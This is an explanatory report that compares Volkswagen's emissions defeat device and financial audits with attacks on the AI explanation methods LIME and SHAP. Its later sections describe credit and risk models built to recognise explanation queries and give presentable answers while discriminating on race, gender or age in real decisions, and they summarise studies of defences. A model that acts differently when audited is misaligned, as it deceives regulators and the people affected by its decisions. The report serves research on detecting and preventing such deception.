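# Emissions cheating and financial auditing as precedents for AI explanations that can be manipulated

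## AI explanations, emissions tests and audits: what is being compared

An AI explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model produced a particular output, such as why it scored a loan applicant as a bad risk. Developers use explanations to find faults in their own models, and other people, such as a refused customer, a court or a financial supervisor, use them as evidence. A weakness of this evidence is that the company whose model is being examined (the audited party) usually computes the explanation itself or controls what an examiner needs to compute it.

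Emissions testing and financial auditing have long worked with evidence that the party being checked can manipulate. Regulators test the exhaust of cars that the manufacturer has built and programmed, and auditors check books that the company has kept. Companies have deceived both regulators and auditors, and lawmakers have rewritten the rules in response.

### One refused loan

Credit is the usual example, partly because the law already requires lenders to give reasons. A US lender that turns down an application must send the applicant a notice with the "principal reasons" (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). If the lender's model is too complex to interpret directly, the lender needs another way to identify those reasons. The common tool is feature attribution, which gives each input, or feature (such as income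 or age), a number for its influence on one decision.

Two explanation methods dominate. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Both methods can work without access to the model's internals. They vary the applicant's data, send the variants to the model and turn the resulting scores into a weight for each feature. An explanation query is an input sent to the model for this purpose rather than to decide a real case.

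In this invented example, a bank's model uses income, age and debt to give each applicant a risk score from 0 to 100, and the bank refuses anyone above 50. An applicant aged 24 earns €28,000 a year, owes €9,000 and scores 70. For comparison, the bank picks an approved customer aged 45 who earns €40,000, owes €3,000 and scores 30. SHAP divides the 40-point gap among the three features, which requires the model's score for every combination of the two people's values for those features.

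| Income | Age | Debt | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €40,000 | 45 | €3,000 | 30 (approved customer) |
| €28,000 | 45 | €3,000 | 42 |
| €40,000 | 24 | €3,000 | 36 |
| €40,000 | 45 | €9,000 | 34 |
| €28,000 | 24 | €3,000 | 66 |
| €28,000 | 45 | €9,000 | 46 |
| €40,000 | 24 | €9,000 | 40 |
| €28,000 | 24 | €9,000 | 70 (refused applicant) |

The six rows in the middle describe nobody who ever applied. They exist only as explanation queries.

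SHAP starts from the approved customer and swaps in the applicant's values one at a time. Debt adds 4 points whenever it is swapped. Income adds 12 points if the age is still 45 but 30 points if the age is already 24, because this model adds extra points for people who are both young and poorly paid. Since the order matters, SHAP averages over all possible orders. Income comes before age in half of them, so its weight is (12 + 30) / 2 = 21. Age adds 6 points when it comes before income and 24 when it comes after, so its weight is (6 + 24) / 2 = 15. The explanation is the sum 70 = 30 + 21 for income + 15 for age + 4 for debt.

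Lundberg and Lee's general version starts from the model's average output over a whole population, and the single comparison customer is a simplification. They proved that only one way of dividing the score meets three conditions: the weights add up to the model's output, an absent feature gets zero weight, and a feature's weight never falls when the model changes in a way that maintains or increases that feature's contribution. The proof holds only after somebody has decided what "absent" means, so it does not show that SHAP gives the one correct answer, as is sometimes assumed. In the loan example, the bank made that decision when it chose the comparison customer. The number of mixtures doubles with each added feature and exceeds a million for twenty features, so practical versions of SHAP query the model on a sample of mixtures and estimate the rest.

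LIME starts from the applicant alone and makes perhaps 5,000 altered copies of her, one slightly older, another with a little more debt, and records the model's score for each. It then fits a simple linear formula g to those scores by minimizing the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))². Here f(z) is the model's score for the altered copy z, g(z) is the formula's score, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as z moves away from the real applicant, so closer copies count more. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. For this applicant, they might be 1.5 points off the score for every extra €1,000 of income and half a point off for every extra year of age. Ribeiro and colleagues conceded that if the model bends sharply close to the applicant, there may be no linear formula that describes it faithfully.

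*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, cites a 2024 survey by the UK's financial authorities in which SHAP was among the explanation methods that firms used most. The paper also reports a suggestion by the international association of insurance supervisors that insurers might deploy complex AI systems only together with tools such as Shapley values or LIME, while recognising the tools' limits.

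### What the audited party controls

In the loan example, the bank decides almost everything that goes into the explanation. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) examines the choices available to a company that explains its own model.

- **The model.** Two models can reach nearly the same decisions and still produce different explanations. On a set of diabetes data, Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) that agreed on 94% of predictions. For a case where both gave the same prediction, the SHAP weights differed.
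- **The explanation method.** SHAP splits a joint effect between the features that cause it, and other methods do not. Shanklin and colleagues give a case in which a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk by 4 units only when they occur together, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries 2.5. The Shapley rule gives 2 to each of the paired features, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either one of the paired features would have lowered the risk by the full 4.
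- **The settings.** LIME's weights depend on how many altered copies the program makes and on how quickly their importance falls with distance.
- **The data.** SHAP needs somebody to compare the applicant with. If the bank swaps its 45-year-old for an approved customer of 24 with the same income and debt, the comparison starts from 36. Income then gets 30 points, debt 4 and age nothing at all. The model has not changed.
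- **The timing.** A bank that computes its own explanations always knows when it is doing so. An outside examiner can keep the date quiet. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, assume an auditor who can only send inputs and read decisions, and a company that does not know when the audit takes place. All the company has to go on is the content of the queries. They stress why this matters: an organisation that knows it is under scrutiny can falsify how its algorithms operate.

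An honest bank has to make these choices too, and several answers can be reasonable. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo illustrated their procedure by comparing the applicant with a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of every feature. Shanklin and colleagues, who discuss this procedure, argue that a profile just over the line for approval better serves the purpose of the legal notice, since that is the standard the applicant failed to meet. The procedure allows either profile, so a bank can pick the more convenient one without lying, which makes this sort of influence hard to object to.

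Developers can go beyond convenient choices and cheat by building a model that detects explanation queries and responds to them differently than to ordinary cases, as Slack and colleagues showed in 2020. A bank could then penalize real applicants for being young while the explanations of its decisions gave age little or no weight.

The comparison with diesel cars comes from Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), two computer scientists in Ljubljana. In *Better Sampling in Explanation Methods Can Prevent Dieselgate-like Deception*, they warned that this weakness would allow "dieselgate type cheating" by the owners of sensitive models. "Dieselgate" is the press's name for the scandal over Volkswagen's engine software, which recognised the official emissions test. The researchers mainly wanted to fix the weakness by generating the variants in a better way, and they used the car case more as a label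 than as an argument.

### Who wants the explanation to be right

Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to explain a model's predictions, not to catch anyone cheating. In one demonstration, they applied it to a program that sorted online messages into Christian and atheist ones with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion but appeared in 22% of the training messages, nearly all of them atheist. A developer would welcome this finding and fix the program.

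Bordt and colleagues call a setting cooperative when everyone involved wants the system to be as good as possible, so whoever provides the explanation looks for the most informative one. Their examples include debugging, scientific research, and a company building a skin-cancer tool with the doctors who will use it. In an adversarial setting, the parties' interests conflict. Their example is again the refused loan. The applicant may want to contest the decision, and the bank expects this, so it has no incentive to reveal how the model works and some incentive to make the decision look incontestable. The method and the code can be identical in both settings.

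Bordt and colleagues conclude from this that explanations of single decisions, computed after the fact, are pointless or even harmful in adversarial settings. The distinction is easier to accept than that conclusion, and real cases often fall between the two kinds of setting. A bank also wants to know whether its model is sound, because bad loans cost it money. It deals with the same supervisor year after year, and Bordt and colleagues observe that repeated dealings give a provider a reason to be truthful that a single encounter does not. A refused applicant cannot count on that incentive, because they may never deal with the bank again.

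### What the two older examinations are for

Emissions tests exist because nobody can measure what every car emits over its lifetime. Governments limit how much of certain pollutants a new car may emit, including nitrogen oxides (NOx), the diesel pollutant at issue in the Volkswagen case, and a manufacturer must show that a car meets the limits before selling it. In the laboratory form of the test, a sample car runs on rollers through a test cycle, a fixed and published speed profile, while instruments analyse the exhaust. The fixed profile makes the result repeatable, so two laboratories should get roughly the same figure for the same car, and a regulator can hold different makes to one standard. But the figure matters only as a stand-in for what the car emits on the road, and it is a good stand-in only if the car behaves on the rollers much as it does in traffic.

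A financial audit deals with a different kind of claim, the accounts that investors and lenders have to rely on but did not draw up and cannot check. *International Standard on Auditing 200*, issued through the International Federation of Accountants, gives the purpose of an audit as raising users' confidence in the accounts. The auditor does this by stating an opinion on whether the accounts follow the applicable reporting rules "in all material respects". An error is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence users' economic decisions.

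The company's management prepares the accounts and remains responsible for them after the audit. As a condition of the audit, management must agree to give the auditor all the relevant information it knows of and unrestricted access to staff. The auditor provides "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from fraud or error. The standard defines this as a high but not absolute level of assurance, because most audit evidence (the information on which the auditor bases the opinion) is persuasive rather than conclusive. The opinion does not cover the company's future or how well its managers run it.

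### The structure they share

Emissions tests, financial audits and AI explanations all follow known procedures. The test cycle and auditing standards are published, and anyone can download the code for LIME and SHAP. In each case, the party being examined controls what is examined. The manufacturer builds and programs the car, the company keeps the ledgers, and the bank runs the model, often on its own computers even while an outsider examines it. Each party also benefits from passing. The carmaker is allowed to sell the car, a company with a clean audit opinion can raise money more easily, and an acceptable explanation leaves the bank's customer with less to contest or its supervisor with fewer questions.

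How closely the cases match depends on how much the party being checked knows about the check. A carmaker knows the test cycle to the second, whereas a company that has read every auditing standard still may not know which invoices the auditor will ask to see. What a bank knows about the explanation method depends on who computes the explanation. A bank that does this itself knows the procedure completely, because it chose the procedure. If an outsider sends the queries instead, the bank may know the common methods but not which one the outsider has chosen.

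## How Volkswagen's software recognised the emissions test, and how it was caught

The main US laboratory test for passenger cars, known as FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 km. In 2006, Volkswagen engineers were designing software that used the published speed profiles of such tests to tell a test from ordinary driving, so that a car could pollute less during a test than on the road. US regulators call such a design a defeat device, which broadly means one that weakens the emissions controls under conditions a driver can expect in normal use.

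The most detailed public account of the software comes from Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It* (2017). They studied the engine control unit, the computer that uses a car's sensor readings to control the fuel injection and exhaust valves. Every car in the Volkswagen case had a unit from the same family, the EDC17, made by the German supplier Bosch. The researchers analysed its firmware (the program stored in the unit) and Bosch's block diagrams of how each function works. Many of the firmware files came from a Volkswagen portal for repair shops, but the diagrams came from websites where car enthusiasts trade material for tuning engines. The researchers therefore could not be certain that the diagrams were genuine, but they checked that the crucial parts matched the code in the firmware, which makes a forgery unlikely.

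### A monitor and a modifier

Contag and colleagues divide a defeat device into two parts. A monitor checks for conditions that rule out an emissions test, and a modifier changes the engine's behaviour once the monitor has ruled a test out.

The monitor mainly has to avoid mistaking a test for an ordinary trip, because the car would then fail in front of the regulator. If it mistakes an ordinary trip for a test, the car runs with full emissions control on the road, which uses some extra fuel and adds some wear to the parts but doesn't look suspicious. A cheating manufacturer is therefore safest with a car that starts every journey in its clean mode and leaves that mode only when something happens that could not happen in a test.

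General Motors used the air conditioning to tell when a car was not being tested, because laboratories at the time tested cars with it off. From 1991 to 1995, the company's Cadillacs gave the engine a richer fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was running. This dealt with a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide above the legal limit. The cars also ran clean on the road when the air conditioning was off, such as on a cool day, but this did not undermine the scheme. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

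The diesel Fiat 500X had a timer, which Contag and colleagues believe they were the first to identify publicly. This car traps nitrogen oxides in a catalyst that fills within 30 to 300 seconds. The engine must then purge the catalyst by burning a richer mixture for 2 to 10 seconds. The firmware held two sets of rules for purging, which the Bosch diagrams label "homologation" (the official approval of a car for sale) and "real driving". The homologation rules could start a purge only within the first 1,600 seconds after the engine started and before the car had burned 1.3 litres of fuel. Once the car passed either limit, only the real-driving rules applied and purges became less frequent.

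This design relies on official tests being short rather than on detecting them, so a regulator could expose it by driving for longer. In February 2016, Fiat Chrysler declared that its diesels had no mechanism to detect a bench test or to run the emissions controls only in the laboratory. Read literally, that statement is compatible with the timer, which starts on every journey. The company had not acknowledged a defeat device when Contag and colleagues published their findings.

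### Seven stored journeys

Volkswagen's monitor was far more elaborate. It is labelled the "customer-specific acoustic condition" in the Bosch diagrams, where the customer is the carmaker. The name fits the monitor's first use, altering the fuel injection, because injection also affects how loudly a diesel engine knocks.

The condition is a single value in the engine software, set to 1 for test mode and 0 for normal driving. When the engine starts, the value becomes 1 if the coolant, fuel and oil are each between −50 and 140 °C and the air pressure is at least 795 hectopascals, roughly the pressure at an altitude of 2,000 metres. Nearly every start meets these requirements, whether in a laboratory or a driveway, so nearly every journey begins in test mode.

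Early versions left test mode after a set time or a set number of engine revolutions, which is not much cleverer than Fiat's timer. A further check appears in firmware from May 2007. The software measured the time t since the car first exceeded a certain speed, and the distance d that the car had covered. It compared these with stored profiles, each consisting of a lower and an upper curve. A journey fits profile number i as long as

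lowerᵢ(t) ≤ d(t) ≤ upperᵢ(t)

has held at every moment so far. A single departure strikes out the profile for the rest of the journey, even if the car later returns to the space between the curves. The value drops to 0 once the journey has left every profile at least once.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that after ten minutes a city profile allows between 3 and 8 km and a motorway profile between 10 and 16 km. A commuter who has covered 12 km has left the city profile but still fits the motorway one, so her car keeps its NOx emissions low. Then she hits a traffic jam, and after twenty minutes she has covered only 13 km, below the motorway profile's minimum of 20 km. She has now left both profiles, and her car starts to emit more NOx.

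The diagrams show five profiles from 2007 and seven from January 2009. Several correspond to official test cycles, though Contag and colleagues could not identify all of them. One profile follows FTP-75 to within 4.2 km. The researchers call such matches close, but 4.2 km is a wide margin on a test of 17.77 km. The width makes sense because a human driver on the rollers never follows the speed profile exactly, and running cleanly on many ordinary trips harms a manufacturer less than failing one test.

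In 2012, parts began to fail in Volkswagen diesels on US roads. According to the statement of facts in the US Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* (2017), which Volkswagen accepted as true, the company's engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode too long during ordinary driving, and that this put more stress on the exhaust system than it could take. In July 2012, they explained this to two supervisors, who each told them to destroy the document they had used to illustrate it.

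The engineers then changed the software so that cars started in road mode, rather than test mode, and switched to test mode when the software recognised a test. If the software missed a test, the car would now fail it, so the software needed better evidence. The engineers added the angle of the steering wheel as a signal, because nobody turns the wheel during a test on rollers. A supervisor approved the change in April 2013. Volkswagen built it into new cars and later installed it in existing ones during maintenance, while telling customers and regulators that the update was an improvement.

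Contag and colleagues found the steering-wheel check in four firmware files for the VW Passat, apparently released in December 2014. Californian regulators were investigating Volkswagen's emissions by then.

### Why switching paid

Diesel engines produce two pollutants that regulators tightly limit, NOx and soot, and some ways of reducing NOx increase soot. A filter in the exhaust collects the soot. As the filter fills, the engine has to work harder to push gas through it, so about every 500 km it has to burn the filter clean by running a hotter exhaust for 10 to 15 minutes. Contag and colleagues describe three ways of reducing NOx, each with its own drawback.

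| Method | How it works | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exhaust gas recirculation | Valves send part of the exhaust back into the engine | More soot, so the filter fills sooner |
| NOx trap | A catalyst stores the gas until the engine purges it with a rich fuel mixture | More fuel and more soot |
| Urea injection | The car injects urea into the exhaust to break down the NOx | A more complex system, and a tank that takes up space and needs refilling |

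According to a New York State legal complaint that Contag and colleagues cite, Volkswagen's soot filter would last only 50,000 miles under normal load, but the company had to meet a standard of 120,000 miles. Relaxing the NOx controls on the road reduced soot and made the filter last longer.

In the 3.0-litre engines, which Audi developed, the software reduced urea use on the road. The car could therefore have a smaller urea tank and a larger boot, and its owner could drive further between services. Buyers notice these benefits, but hardly any of them measure NOx. Volkswagen's supervisors had concluded that they could not design a diesel that met the US limits for 2007 and also attracted enough American customers.

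### Bosch's code and the carmakers' settings

Bosch built the control units and wrote their software. The carmakers then adapted the software to each model by setting parameters such as thresholds, time limits and curves. These parameters included Fiat's 1,600 seconds and the curves in Volkswagen's profiles. Contag and colleagues found no evidence that any carmaker wrote code for the units, but they found what they call strong evidence that Bosch created both defeat devices and that Volkswagen and Fiat enabled them.

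This arrangement divides the cheat between two companies. Code that compares a distance with a pair of curves could serve many purposes, and it recognises FTP-75 only after somebody has entered curves that fit that test. The labels in the Fiat diagrams are harder to explain innocently, because they suggest that whoever drew the diagrams understood what the two sets of rules were for.

Volkswagen gave a different account in the statement of facts that it agreed with the US Department of Justice. It said that its employees designed and created the function with staff of a Berlin engineering firm in which it held half the shares, and that they borrowed the concept from Audi. The two accounts are compatible if Volkswagen specified the function and Bosch programmed it. Contag and colleagues note that the exact terms of business between Bosch and its customers are not public, so it remains unclear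 who proposed what.

People inside Volkswagen knew the software's purpose. In May 2006, an engineer warned colleagues by email that the acoustic function was "pure" cycle-beating and that they could not use it in that form for the US project. Lower-level engineers objected again that autumn. At a November meeting, a supervisor in charge of engine development decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

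### Three cars on the road

Some people suspected cheating long before anyone could prove it. Schwarzer, in *Ten years of the diesel scandal* (2025), recalls that in 2007 an anonymous letter to the editor of a German publication accused Audi of cheating on the emissions test. The editor saw a possible story but had no way to check it. In 2012, Axel Friedrich, a former official of Germany's environment agency, told Schwarzer that the industry was cheating, because the pollution measured in European cities did not match the laboratory limits. Schwarzer wanted proof, which became possible when portable measuring equipment shrank enough to fit in the boot and on the tow bar of a car.

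The decisive measurements came from the United States, where the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental research organisation, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars in traffic. The ICCT expected US diesels to be fairly clean, because US limits were stricter than European ones, and hoped to use the results to improve cars in Europe, not to find cheating. According to slides from West Virginia University (2019), the award was about $69,000 and "serendipity played a major role".

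Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, drove three diesel cars over five Californian routes that included motorways, city streets and hills. Vehicle A emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for NOx, and Vehicle B emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Vehicle C stayed at or below the limit except on a hilly rural route, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

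Vehicles A and B were also tested on rollers at the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air-quality regulator. Both passed, emitting 0.022 and 0.016 grams of NOx per kilometre against a limit of about 0.043. Both vehicles were Volkswagens, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

The results were awkward for Volkswagen because the same cars had high emissions on the road but passed in the laboratory. That contrast was evidence against a broken part, and Thompson and colleagues found no fault codes in any of the three cars. Cold engines emit more NOx, but the engines in the road tests were already warm. Burning the soot filter clean raised Vehicle A's emissions by roughly 19% to 90%, far too little to explain a factor of 15.

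None of this proved that anyone had cheated, because nobody could tell a defeat device from a badly designed exhaust system by road results alone. Vehicle B met the limit on flat stretches of motorway with the cruise control at 120 km/h, and Thompson and colleagues warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars. Other diesels also did badly on the road. In October 2014, the ICCT (2014) combined the American results with European data, covering 15 cars and 97 trips. Schwarzer reports that these cars exceeded the NOx limits sevenfold on average, although some complied and others were more than 24 times over.

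### Eighteen months of false answers

Volkswagen employees learned of the West Virginia results around March 2014. In late April, an internal presentation to a supervisor set out the fines the company could face if US regulators discovered the device. Supervisors decided to hide it while appearing to cooperate.

CARB worked with the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), asking Volkswagen increasingly specific questions and running more tests of its own. In October 2014, Volkswagen employees told CARB that driving patterns and technical problems explained the gap between road and laboratory emissions. The company also offered software and hardware fixes that did not address the real cause. In March 2015, Audi employees assured CARB that the 3.0-litre cars did not have the same problem, and CARB approved the 2016 models the next day.

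The regulators threatened to withhold the certificates that Volkswagen needed to sell its 2016 models in the United States. On 18 August 2015, Volkswagen supervisors approved a script that would keep the device secret at a meeting with CARB the next day. At the meeting, one employee disobeyed and explained that some cars treated their exhaust differently on the test rollers than on the road.

On 3 September, a supervisor admitted to CARB and the EPA that Volkswagen had installed a defeat device. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* (2015) reports that the company also disclosed that all three generations of the engine had a second set of settings intended to run only during certification tests.

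The EPA made its accusation public on 18 September. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* counted roughly 482,000 cars and credited West Virginia University and the ICCT with raising concerns. The count rose when the case expanded to include 3.0-litre engines. Volkswagen denied on 2 November that these engines contained any forbidden software, but Audi conceded on 19 November that they did. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* gives a total of about 590,000 US cars from model years 2009 to 2016. The 2.0-litre cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx and the 3.0-litre cars up to nine times. The numbers were much larger outside the United States. According to Schwarzer, Volkswagen had to admit within days of the EPA's accusation that around eleven million cars had the device.

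As the company prepared its confession, about 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents. Several had taken a company lawyer's remarks as a suggestion to do so. Volkswagen later recovered many of the files.

In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements. It also agreed to pay $4.3 billion, made up of a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties (US Department of Justice, *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*). Earlier settlements over the cars and the environmental harm came to $14.7 billion and $1 billion, bringing the US total to about $20 billion.

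Volkswagen also had to accept an independent monitor for at least three years and to test its cars on the road with the type of portable equipment that had revealed its cheating. The EU has since made road tests compulsory for all manufacturers.

US prosecutors charged six Volkswagen executives and employees. In May 2025, a court in Braunschweig sentenced one of them, Jens Hadler, the former head of engine development, to four and a half years in prison. The verdict was not yet final when Schwarzer reported it.

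### What reading the code added

According to the official accounts, measurements and regulatory pressure led to the discovery. Road tests showed that the laboratory results were misleading, and the threat to the certificates led the company to explain why. Reading the software became most useful afterwards, for finding out how the device worked and how widely it had been installed.

Contag and colleagues wrote a program called CurveDiff that searches firmware for the pattern of the Volkswagen monitor. It looks for pairs of calculations that use the same elapsed time to read values from two different curves. It then checks whether the software uses the two values as the lower and upper bounds for a third, such as the distance driven. If so, the program compares the curves with published test cycles. A match is hard to dispute because, although a manufacturer might have an innocent reason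 for a timer, it is difficult to think of one for storing the outline of an official emissions test.

CurveDiff flagged potential defeat devices in 406 of 926 firmware files, over a period of eight years. A flag means the software checks for a test, but does not establish what the engine then does differently. In at least 268 of the 406 files, the result of the check could affect exhaust gas recirculation, and the researchers confirmed that it did change the recirculation settings in 247 of these. The files came from Volkswagen's repair portal and from tuning enthusiasts, so we cannot infer from them what share of cars on the road had the device.

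CurveDiff is at least a hundred times faster than testing a car on the rollers, and it needs no car. But the researchers built it after they had analysed Volkswagen's defeat device by hand, and they had started with that device because the company had already confessed. CurveDiff finds monitors that compare a journey with stored curves, so it would miss Fiat's timer or a monitor that relied on the laboratory's temperature or air pressure.

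Code analysis has also supplied evidence for the courts. Felix Domke, a co-author of the Contag study, has examined the engine software of dozens of cars since 2015. In *10 years of Dieselgate*, written with Karsten Burger, he reports that courts usually ruled that the suspicious logic he found was a defeat device. Burger, a court expert, has the difficult task of documenting this software in a form that stands up in court, although nobody meant the public to understand it.

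## How an explanation query resembles an emissions test

A model that gives presentable answers to explanation queries but applies a different rule to real applicants behaves much as Volkswagen's cars did. The test cycle corresponds to the scheme that generates the queries, the laboratory to the audit, the road to live decisions, and the car's clean mode to the presentable answers. Some of these pairs match much better than others.

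The test cycle and the query scheme are both public, but only the test cycle is fixed, so Volkswagen could store its outline. LIME and SHAP draw many of their queries at random, so a company can know in advance only what such queries tend to look like. The company also has less evidence for detecting a test, because a credit model has to score each row of data as it arrives, whereas Volkswagen's software could monitor a drive for several minutes before classifying it. A run of queries does provide some evidence, because an explanation method submits thousands of near-copies of one person's data. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore suggest explaining several cases at once and shuffling their queries together.

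Software can detect a laboratory test from physical signs, such as a steering wheel that stays still while the wheels turn. An outside audit can be harder to detect because the auditor's queries can arrive through the same web form as ordinary applications. The volume of queries may still look odd, so Carmichael and Scheirer advise auditors to limit the rate at which they send them. An audit that a bank has arranged with its supervisor and hosts on the bank's own computers is easier to detect, which makes it more like a laboratory test.

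The analogy is weakest for live decisions. A car emits the same kinds of gas on the road as on the test rollers, and a portable instrument can measure them in grams per kilometre. A live credit decision is only a yes or a no, and doesn't show how much weight the model gave to age. An examiner who wants to know why the model refused a real applicant has to send more queries, which may also return explanations that merely look acceptable. Examiners therefore have no direct equivalent of West Virginia University's road measurements, although they can collect the decisions and look for patterns in them.

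The closest parallel is between the clean mode of Volkswagen's cars and the model's presentable answers. The cars did emit little NOx in the laboratory, and the instruments there measured it correctly. LIME and SHAP can likewise accurately describe the answers they receive, even though those answers come from a rule that the model does not apply to real people, so checking the explanation software for faults would find nothing.

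Detection mistakes are less dangerous for the owner of a deceptive model than they were for Volkswagen. A car that mistook a test for ordinary driving would fail the test, so an unreliable detector would have exposed Volkswagen within a few tests. An explanation summarises thousands of answers, and a few revealing ones may disappear in the average. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated part of the experiment with which Slack and colleagues demonstrated the weakness in 2020, varying how well the model recognised explanation queries. They measured this by the F1 score, which reaches 1 only if the model catches every query and raises no false alarms. LIME withstood the deception up to a score of about 0.75 and then failed quickly. SHAP began to fail at about 0.5 but declined gradually.

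### Why the queries stand out

Standard explanation methods may send queries that do not look like real cases, which is a problem for defenders. LIME alters each feature separately and SHAP mixes values from different cases, but neither checks that the new combination makes sense. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja give the example of a model that uses the size and price of houses. To explain its output for a large house, SHAP hides the price and fills in prices from the training data, some of which belong to small houses. The model then receives several large, very cheap houses, which would hardly ever appear in ordinary use.

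The difference between real records and LIME's altered copies is visible in plots of the COMPAS data, which cover 6,172 Florida defendants and the risk of reoffending that a tool used by some US courts assigned to them. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja plotted the records and the copies together in two dimensions, as did Chauhan and colleagues, and in both plots the copies form their own cluster.

Querying the model only about real people would be the simplest remedy, but Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja consider it inadequate for realistic problems because too few real cases lie close to the one being explained.

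### Drawing more realistic queries

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja kept the explanation methods but produced the variants with a generator, a program that learns from real data which values go together and creates new cases with the same patterns. A generator trained on house sales would usually pair large houses with high prices. The researchers tried three kinds of generator, and the most effective one builds random decision trees from the data and creates each new case by following paths through them.

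They tested LIME, SHAP and an older attribution method called IME. Like SHAP, IME estimates Shapley values, but it is slow because it averages many direct comparisons instead of fitting a linear formula. For one model trained on the COMPAS data, IME needed about 45,000 samples with its original variants and 27,000 with the tree-based generator.

The trial used COMPAS data on defendants, data on 1,000 German loan applicants, and violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities. The deceptive model decided real cases by a single sensitive feature: race for the defendants, gender for the loan applicants, and the white share of the population for the communities. For inputs it classified as explanation queries, it used an unrelated feature instead. Some versions of the model were built to detect the old kind of query, and others were trained on the new generator's output, as a well-informed company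 might arrange. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the explanation correctly ranked the sensitive feature first.

| Data | Method | Original queries | Generator, unprepared deceiver | Generator, prepared deceiver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defendants | LIME | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Defendants | SHAP | 43 | 93 | 20 |
| Defendants | IME | 77 | 77 | 75 |
| Loan applicants | LIME | 0 | 100 | 92 |
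| Loan applicants | SHAP | 10 | 28 | 0 |
| Loan applicants | IME | 67 | 60 | 64 |
| Communities | LIME | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Communities | SHAP | 18 | 24 | 0 |
| Communities | IME | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The generator protected LIME on the data about defendants and loan applicants, even when the deceiver had prepared for it, but it didn't help on the data about communities. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suspect that it failed there because many features in that dataset are shares of a whole. The ethnic groups in a town must add up to 100% of its population, so a generated town whose groups add up to 108% is recognizably fake. A version of LIME called CLIME lets experts write such constraints by hand, but Carmichael and Scheirer note that it requires discrete data, and these percentages are continuous.

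SHAP did well only on the defendants, and only against an unprepared deceptive model. This is probably because it still mixes generated values with the applicant's own, and the combination can be unrealistic even when each part is realistic. IME held up on two of the three datasets without any repair, and the researchers recommend it for sensitive uses. Its 8% on the communities dataset weakens that recommendation, though it reached 57% there against a model that hid behind two unrelated features instead of one.

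The repair requires the auditor to have data on which to train a generator. In the trial, this was the model's own training data, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want the law to give inspecting authorities access to such data. The generator also changes the explanations of models that were not built to deceive, slightly for SHAP and IME but considerably for LIME. Some loss of information is hard to avoid, because if the generator never produces a large, cheap house, the auditor cannot learn from it what the model would do with one.

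Realistic queries are harder to recognise, but a deceiver can respond by becoming more cautious. In a further experiment on the COMPAS data, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja varied how certain the deceptive model had to be that a case was real before it used race. At the standard setting, a model prepared for LIME's original queries used race for 98% of real defendants. A model prepared for the tree-based generator used it for only 54%, because it misclassified so many real defendants as queries, and LIME with the generator still ranked race first in 75% of cases. (The main trial had given 100% for the same setting, so the results vary considerably between runs.) At the next level of caution, LIME no longer ranked race first in any case, but the model used race for only 28% of real defendants.

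Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja conclude that their improved methods remain robust enough against cautious deceivers. That is too generous to LIME, which missed all of the remaining discrimination. The improved methods did reduce the discrimination, however. An emissions test that looked like ordinary driving would similarly reduce pollution, because a manufacturer would have to let its cars run clean on most ordinary trips or risk failing. If queries and real cases were indistinguishable, a model could not treat them differently, but no generator in the trial came close to that on every data set.

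Chauhan and colleagues tried a simpler fix, multiplying each feature's LIME weight by its SHAP weight. The combined explanation's accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the F1 score for recognising queries reached about 0.75, and then fell more gradually than LIME's. But the deceptive models in this test had learned to recognise queries from LIME or SHAP, not from the combination, and the researchers concede that this rules out a fair comparison. Because a product is close to zero whenever either factor is, a deceiver who thoroughly fools one method may also fool the combination.

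### Comparing the answers instead

Carmichael and Scheirer leave the queries largely as they are and examine the model's answers. Their approach resembles the way West Virginia University's measurements exposed Volkswagen, because it compares behaviour under test with behaviour in ordinary use. The auditor first collects a sample of real cases and records the model's decision on each. For every explanation query, a program then finds the 15 most similar real cases and computes

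score = d_other / (d_other + d_same)

Here d_same is the distance from the query to the farthest of these neighbours that got the same decision as the query, and d_other is the distance to the farthest that got the opposite decision. Suppose the query is an altered copy of the refused applicant, and the bank's model approves it. If the farthest approved neighbour is at distance 1 and the farthest refused one is at distance 3, the score is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75 and the answer looks normal. If the distances are reversed, the score is 0.25. If the model refused all 15 neighbours, the score is 0.

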